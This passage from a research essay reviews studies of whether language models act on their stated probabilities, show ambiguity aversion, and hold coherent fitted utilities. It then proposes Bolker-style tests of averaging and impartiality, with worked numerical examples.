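Most of those models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones appear more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether a single hidden number for each case can predict everything a model says and does about it. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: testing for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model gave three probability judgements and made 13 decisions.

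Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They required the chance of acting to rise with the number, since otherwise a single number could encode any behaviour. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The stated probability alone provided over 90% of this predictive power in the best models.

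Twelve of the decisions presented four sets of odds in three ways. In one version, for example, the model should act if the probability is above one third. In another, it can take a bet that wins 2 or loses 1. In the third, missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm. These are the same problem for an agent that maximises expected utility on the stated scale, but weaker models often required a higher probability to bet. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

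Smolin and Wilder note that aversion to risk could explain this reluctance to bet, but the worst-case rule could explain it too. Suppose a model follows that rule and treats every probability from 0.25 to 0.45 as possible. The bet's worst expected value is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, so the model refuses it. In the version with costs, the worst expected cost is 0.75 if the model acts and 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 if it doesn't, so it acts. An agent with one probability and these utilities would act in both versions or in neither, unless the probability were exactly one third.

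However, giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. An agent with a credal set would need two numbers, its lowest and highest probability, unless one determined the other. This is some reason to doubt that credal sets had much influence on these choices. The result doesn't show that the hidden number is an additive probability, because each case concerns a single event and its negation.

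The nine models in this study include GLM-5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, so the evidence covers some capable models of 2026. It doesn't cover GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which did well in Potash's tests of stated probabilities.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief varies from one conversation to another. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a case's probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written.

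This variation complicates the test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which takes the probability and the diagnosis from separate conversations. Even if a model acts on its belief within each conversation, the diagnosis can add information about the patient beyond what the probability provides, much as a second reading from an imprecise thermometer improves on the first. This effect might explain violations as small as GPT-5's.

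### Training a model to act on its beliefs

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (October 2026) tested six small models: three versions of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5. They first gave each model only the evidence and asked for the probability of an event. Then they added the cost of each error and asked for a probability and a decision together. In one case, a university can offer support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of a dropout is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%.

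This design distinguishes two mistakes. A model may choose an action that contradicts the probability in the same answer, or it may change its probability because the stakes have changed. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own probabilities, and larger models did hardly better. Reasoning first reduced the share of contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models.

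Introducing the costs also shifted the models' probabilities by roughly 0.1 to 0.27, after allowing for random variation. This is a problem for any method that derives beliefs from choices, because Savage's fourth postulate requires comparisons of likelihood to stay the same whatever the prizes are. A model whose beliefs change with the stakes may not satisfy it.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on their own earlier probabilities, paired with the decisions those probabilities implied. They didn't use the true outcomes, so they were training the models for consistency rather than accuracy. Training on short answers reduced both mistakes for every model, and the shift in probabilities fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Decisions stayed nearly as consistent in subject areas left out of the training. When the training left out a whole type of payoff, such as bets and trades, 16% to 43%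 of decisions still contradicted the stated probability.

Training with written reasoning worked better on familiar types of payoff, where the three best models made under 2% of such errors. On unfamiliar types, three of the six models did worse than they had with reasoning before training. They seem to have learned partly how to handle particular kinds of problem and only partly the general rule.

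The researchers also replaced one or both costs in some problems with irrelevant sentences of the same length. A probability alone doesn't determine a decision, so the right response is to name the missing cost and decline to choose. Without reasoning, the untrained models identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training on short answers, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%. When one trained model checked for missing costs and another made the decision, the pair got the whole task right 88% to 99% of the time for five of the six models.

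### Preferring the known urn

None of these tests measures whether a model treats unknown chances differently from known ones, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on an unknown mix with the same expected value. It reports "near-complete ambiguity aversion" in models that reason before answering. Its main example, the small open model Qwen3-4B, strongly favoured the known chance even though the wording was meant to be neutral.

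The preference stands out because Qwen3-4B otherwise came close to maximising expected value. It weighted stated chances nearly in line with their actual values and showed little loss aversion. More generally, Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models' choices satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence more often.

A model that chooses the known bet may still have additive beliefs, since it might suspect that the organiser rigged the unknown urn against it. To rule this out, experimenters need to let the model bet on either colour in the unknown urn. If it prefers a known 50% chance to a bet on red and also to a bet on black, no additive probability fits its choices.

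An agent can choose the known urn almost 100% of the time and still prefer it only very weakly. If it considers both colours equally likely, it is indifferent between the two bets, so even a very slight habit of choosing the clearer option would decide every choice. Experimenters could measure the strength of the preference by raising the prize on the unknown urn. Suppose the known bet pays $10 and utility equals money. An agent that uses a capacity of 0.4 for each colour switches to the unknown urn only when its prize exceeds $12.50, since 0.4 × 12.50 equals 0.5 × 10. An agent that was only breaking a tie switches as soon as the prize exceeds $10.

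The model might also be repeating a textbook answer. Ellsberg's problem is famous, and the model's training data probably includes many descriptions of people choosing the known urn. Tak and colleagues found that prompting Qwen3-4B to adopt a sad persona slightly strengthened its preference for the known urn, while adding a representation of sadness to its internal activations weakened the preference, especially for large prizes. These results don't show whether the answer is memorised, because such interventions could also disturb a memorised answer.

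A better test would present the same problem without urns or coloured balls. The release system could choose between two backup servers, one with a known failure rate of 50% and one with an unknown failure rate. If it avoids the unknown server and demands about the same premium as with the urns, memory of the textbook example becomes a less likely explanation. Experimenters could also show the model a growing number of draws from the unknown urn, half of them red. The premium should shrink as the draws accumulate if the model is averse to ambiguity, but it need not if the model is repeating the textbook answer.

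A capacity should also predict choices that researchers didn't use to estimate it. They could estimate a model's capacity from bets on single colours and pairs of colours, use the Choquet integral to predict its choices between bets with three different payoffs, and compare these predictions with those of the best additive probability. This would apply Smolin and Wilder's method, which predicts unseen answers, to a problem with more than two possibilities. If the capacity predicted better across many unfamiliar settings, it would be a useful description of the model's behaviour, even if the model had learned that behaviour from textbooks.

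The evidence on ambiguity is older and narrower than the evidence on stated beliefs. Tak and colleagues' study dates from January 2026, so it excludes later frontier models, and Helzner tested only models from 2024 on urn problems. To find out where the preference for known chances comes from, researchers could train a small model on text with Ellsberg's problem and discussions of it removed. If that model still preferred known chances, it couldn't be repeating the textbook answer.

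## How could averaging and impartiality be tested on a language model?

The tests described so far mostly use bets or decisions with stated payoffs. Bolker's theorem instead starts from a ranking of propositions, which we can think of as pieces of news. Researchers already collect similar rankings from language models, but to study the models' values rather than to recover their probabilities.

### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

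The nearest existing evidence is in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They gave 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They presented the descriptions as observations about the world and asked each model which implied state of the world it would prefer. This is close to asking for a ranking by desirability.

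A model's answers vary, so Mazeika and colleagues repeated each question and swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome x a utility with a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the model's choices:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1.5 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher mean 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

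Some options were lotteries with stated chances, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Mazeika and colleagues compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, and found a smaller gap in more capable models. They found a similar trend for "implicit lotteries", where the model has to estimate the chances itself. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the expected utility over the individual candidates. Across models, the size of this gap correlated at −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

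The implicit lotteries matter more here, because "A Democrat wins" is the "or" of the propositions that each Democratic candidate wins. But the size of the gap between the utility of the "or" and the candidates' expected utility doesn't by itself show whether averaging holds. Suppose two equally likely candidates have utilities of 1.0 and 1.2. If the model gives the "or" a utility of 1.25, the gap is only 0.15, but averaging fails because 1.25 is higher than both utilities. If the candidates' utilities are −1 and 2 and the "or" gets 1.5, the gap is 1.0, but averaging holds because 1.5 is between them. Measuring the gap also requires a probability for each candidate, which Bolker's approach would try to infer from the ranking.

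### How stable are the fitted utilities?

The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, reworded them, added typos, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long software logs. Other changes have larger effects; *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the context in which it is deployed.

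Forcing a choice can also create a ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it valued lives equally regardless of nationality. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they gave one of these answers to between 48% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

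The neutral answer "equal preference" indicates a tie, which the impartiality test needs. The other neutral answer, "depends", may mean that the model can't compare the options, which would violate the completeness condition in Bolker's theorem. A replication of the method in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each unusable answer as half a vote for each option, which would make a refusal look like a tie in an impartiality test.

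Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, checked whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used another model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which gave a seven-step ladder. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer a better version of that outcome. They compared each of 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives and required that the model never choose a higher step less often than a lower one. GPT-5.4 met this requirement in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%. Because one small dip counts as a failure, these figures may overstate how disordered the preferences are. Still, a utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may not fit slight variations on them.

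### Axiom tests on portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models without reasoning. Each question described portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, and the model answered with one letter. For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the model's internal score for each letter, which shows how strong a preference is without repeated sampling.

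They also separated the model's preference from the effect of listing order. Suppose the first-listed portfolio scores 3 higher than the other, and after the two swap places, the one now listed first scores 1 higher. Then being listed first contributes 2 to the original difference, and the preference for the portfolio that was originally first contributes 1.

After this correction, every model always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and 86% to 100% of the triples that tested transitivity passed. The strength of preferences was less stable. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others should not change the odds between those two. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. For a single menu, a score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

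When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models chose the same letter at least 95% of the time. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' suggestion that models often express indifference by always choosing "A" or always choosing "B". They found that the utilities fit better when they averaged over both orders of the options, which turns such answers into ties.

These results favour a test that compares propositions two at a time, presents each pair in both orders, and relies more on which proposition the model prefers than on how strongly it prefers it. But the portfolios came with stated risks, so they can't show what probabilities a model assigns by itself. None of these studies tests impartiality, and there may be no published test of it on a language model. The protocol below is derived from Bolker's theorem, not taken from any of these studies.

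### A test of averaging

Suppose an experimenter tells a model that an alert had exactly one of four causes: a false alarm, a failed disk, a software bug or an attacker. The experimenter then asks which of two pieces of news the model would rather receive. The prompt gives no probabilities, because the aim is to find out what the model assumes.

To test averaging, the experimenter picks two causes, such as a false alarm and an attacker, where the model clearly ranks one above the other. The model then compares each with "a false alarm or an attacker". The experimenter should state in the prompt that nobody knows yet which it was, so that the model doesn't read the "or" as offering a choice. Averaging fails if the combination ranks above both causes or below both. The experimenter repeats this for many pairs and counts the failures. If the model ranked the three options at random, the combination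 would still fall in the middle a third of the time.

Noise can look like a failure of averaging when one cause is much more likely than the other. Suppose A has utility 1, B has utility 0, and A has 90% of the pair's combined probability, so "A or B" has utility 0.9. If each utility has a variance of 0.25, the model chooses A over "A or B" in only 56% of answers. If the experimenter asks 20 times, "A or B" has nearly a one in four chance of winning a majority. The experimenter should therefore count only differences too large to be noise, and include pairs whose causes are about equally likely.

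A model might also rank options lower because they are long or vague. To check this, the experimenter can compare "a failed disk" with "a failed disk and a coin landed heads, or a failed disk and a coin landed tails". These are the same proposition, so the model should rank them equally. If it ranks the longer version lower, the wording explains at least some of the test failures.

### A test of impartiality

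Next, the experimenter looks for two causes that the model ranks equally, say the disk and the bug. The model compares their combinations with a third cause, which should be better than both in some questions and worse in others. If a quotient of two measures represents the ranking, the results must follow one of these patterns, unless the disk and the bug are equally likely and every comparison is a tie:

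| Third cause | If the disk is less likely than the bug | If the disk is more likely than the bug |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm (better) | "Disk or false alarm" ranks higher | "Bug or false alarm" ranks higher |
| Attacker (worse) | "Bug or attacker" ranks higher | "Disk or attacker" ranks higher |

Using more third causes makes the test stricter. With two better and two worse ones, there are 16 possible patterns without ties and only two fit, so random answers would pass one time in eight.

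The main difficulty is that an agent may seem indifferent between two options when it slightly prefers one. Suppose the disk has desirability 5.2, the bug 5, a false alarm 10 and an attacker 0, and all four are equally likely. "Disk or false alarm" then beats "bug or false alarm" by 7.6 to 7.5, and "disk or attacker" beats "bug or attacker" by 2.6 to 2.5. The disk wins both times, which looks like a violation even though the agent maximises expected utility.

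The experimenter can avoid this by making the disk failure slightly worse, for example by adding an hour of repairs, until the model clearly ranks it below the bug. If both combinations with the disk still rank higher, no quotient fits, because the two results require opposite orders of likelihood. This version needs no ties and can rule out a quotient with a finite set of prompts.

A clear failure wouldn't show that the model lacks an additive probability, since a disappointment-averse agent with additive probabilities would fail too. The model's values might also change between prompts, so the experimenter should keep the context the same and repeat the comparisons.

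### From desirabilities to probabilities

If the ranking passes both tests, the experimenter can try to infer probabilities. Suppose A, B and "A or B" have desirabilities of 10, 2 and 4. If A has a share w of the pair's probability, then 10w + 2(1 − w) = 4, so w is 1/4. In general,

P(A)/P(B) = (U(A or B) − U(B)) / (U(A) − U(A or B))

In the example, this is 2/6, so B is three times as likely as A.

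A third proposition, C, provides a check. If C has desirability 6 and "B or C" has desirability 5, the same formula implies that B is a third as likely as C. A must then be 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 as likely as C, so "A or C" must have desirability 6.4. If its desirability is 7 instead, the formula implies that A is a third as likely as C, and no single set of probabilities fits all three pairs.

These calculations need desirabilities, but a utility fitted to noisy choices may be on a different scale. Suppose the fitted utilities are the squares of the desirabilities. They put the propositions in the same order, but the ratio of A to B comes out as 1/7 instead of 1/3. The check barely reveals this error, because the ratios for A to B and B to C multiply to 0.075 and the direct ratio for A to C is 0.084, a difference that noise could easily hide.

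Even the right kind of scale doesn't fully determine the probabilities, because of the rotation described earlier. If we multiply each probability by 1 + 0.1U and rescale, A's share of the pair rises from 25% to about 36%. The ranking stays the same, and the ratios for the three pairs still agree.

An experimenter can avoid fitted utilities by searching directly for a P and an N that reproduce the model's ranking. Four causes have 15 possible combinations, which make 105 pairs. Asking about each pair ten times in each order takes 2,100 questions, compared with about 420,000 in the main experiment by Ajayi and colleagues. The experimenter can fit P and N to some of the pairs and use them to predict the rest. Accurate predictions would show that a quotient fits these 15 propositions, but the model might still rank a new, more specific proposition in a way that no quotient fits.

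The experimenter can resolve the remaining freedom by using stated chances. They offer a second piece of news, "It was A or B, with a 25% chance that it was A", and adjust the percentage until the model ranks it equally with "A or B". If the model treats "A or B" as a lottery weighted by the model's own probabilities, this percentage is A's share of the probability of "A or B". The method also works for an agent with disappointment aversion, but it relies on the kind of stated gamble that Bolker's theory was meant to avoid.

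It also assumes that the model treats stated and unstated chances alike, which it wouldn't if it were averse to ambiguity. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and a cautious model always gives the better member of a pair a weight of 0.4. The inferred ratio is then 2/3 for A to B, for B to C and for A to C. The first two ratios should multiply to give the third, but their product is 4/9. The check would therefore reveal a departure from additive probability that no single pair could show.
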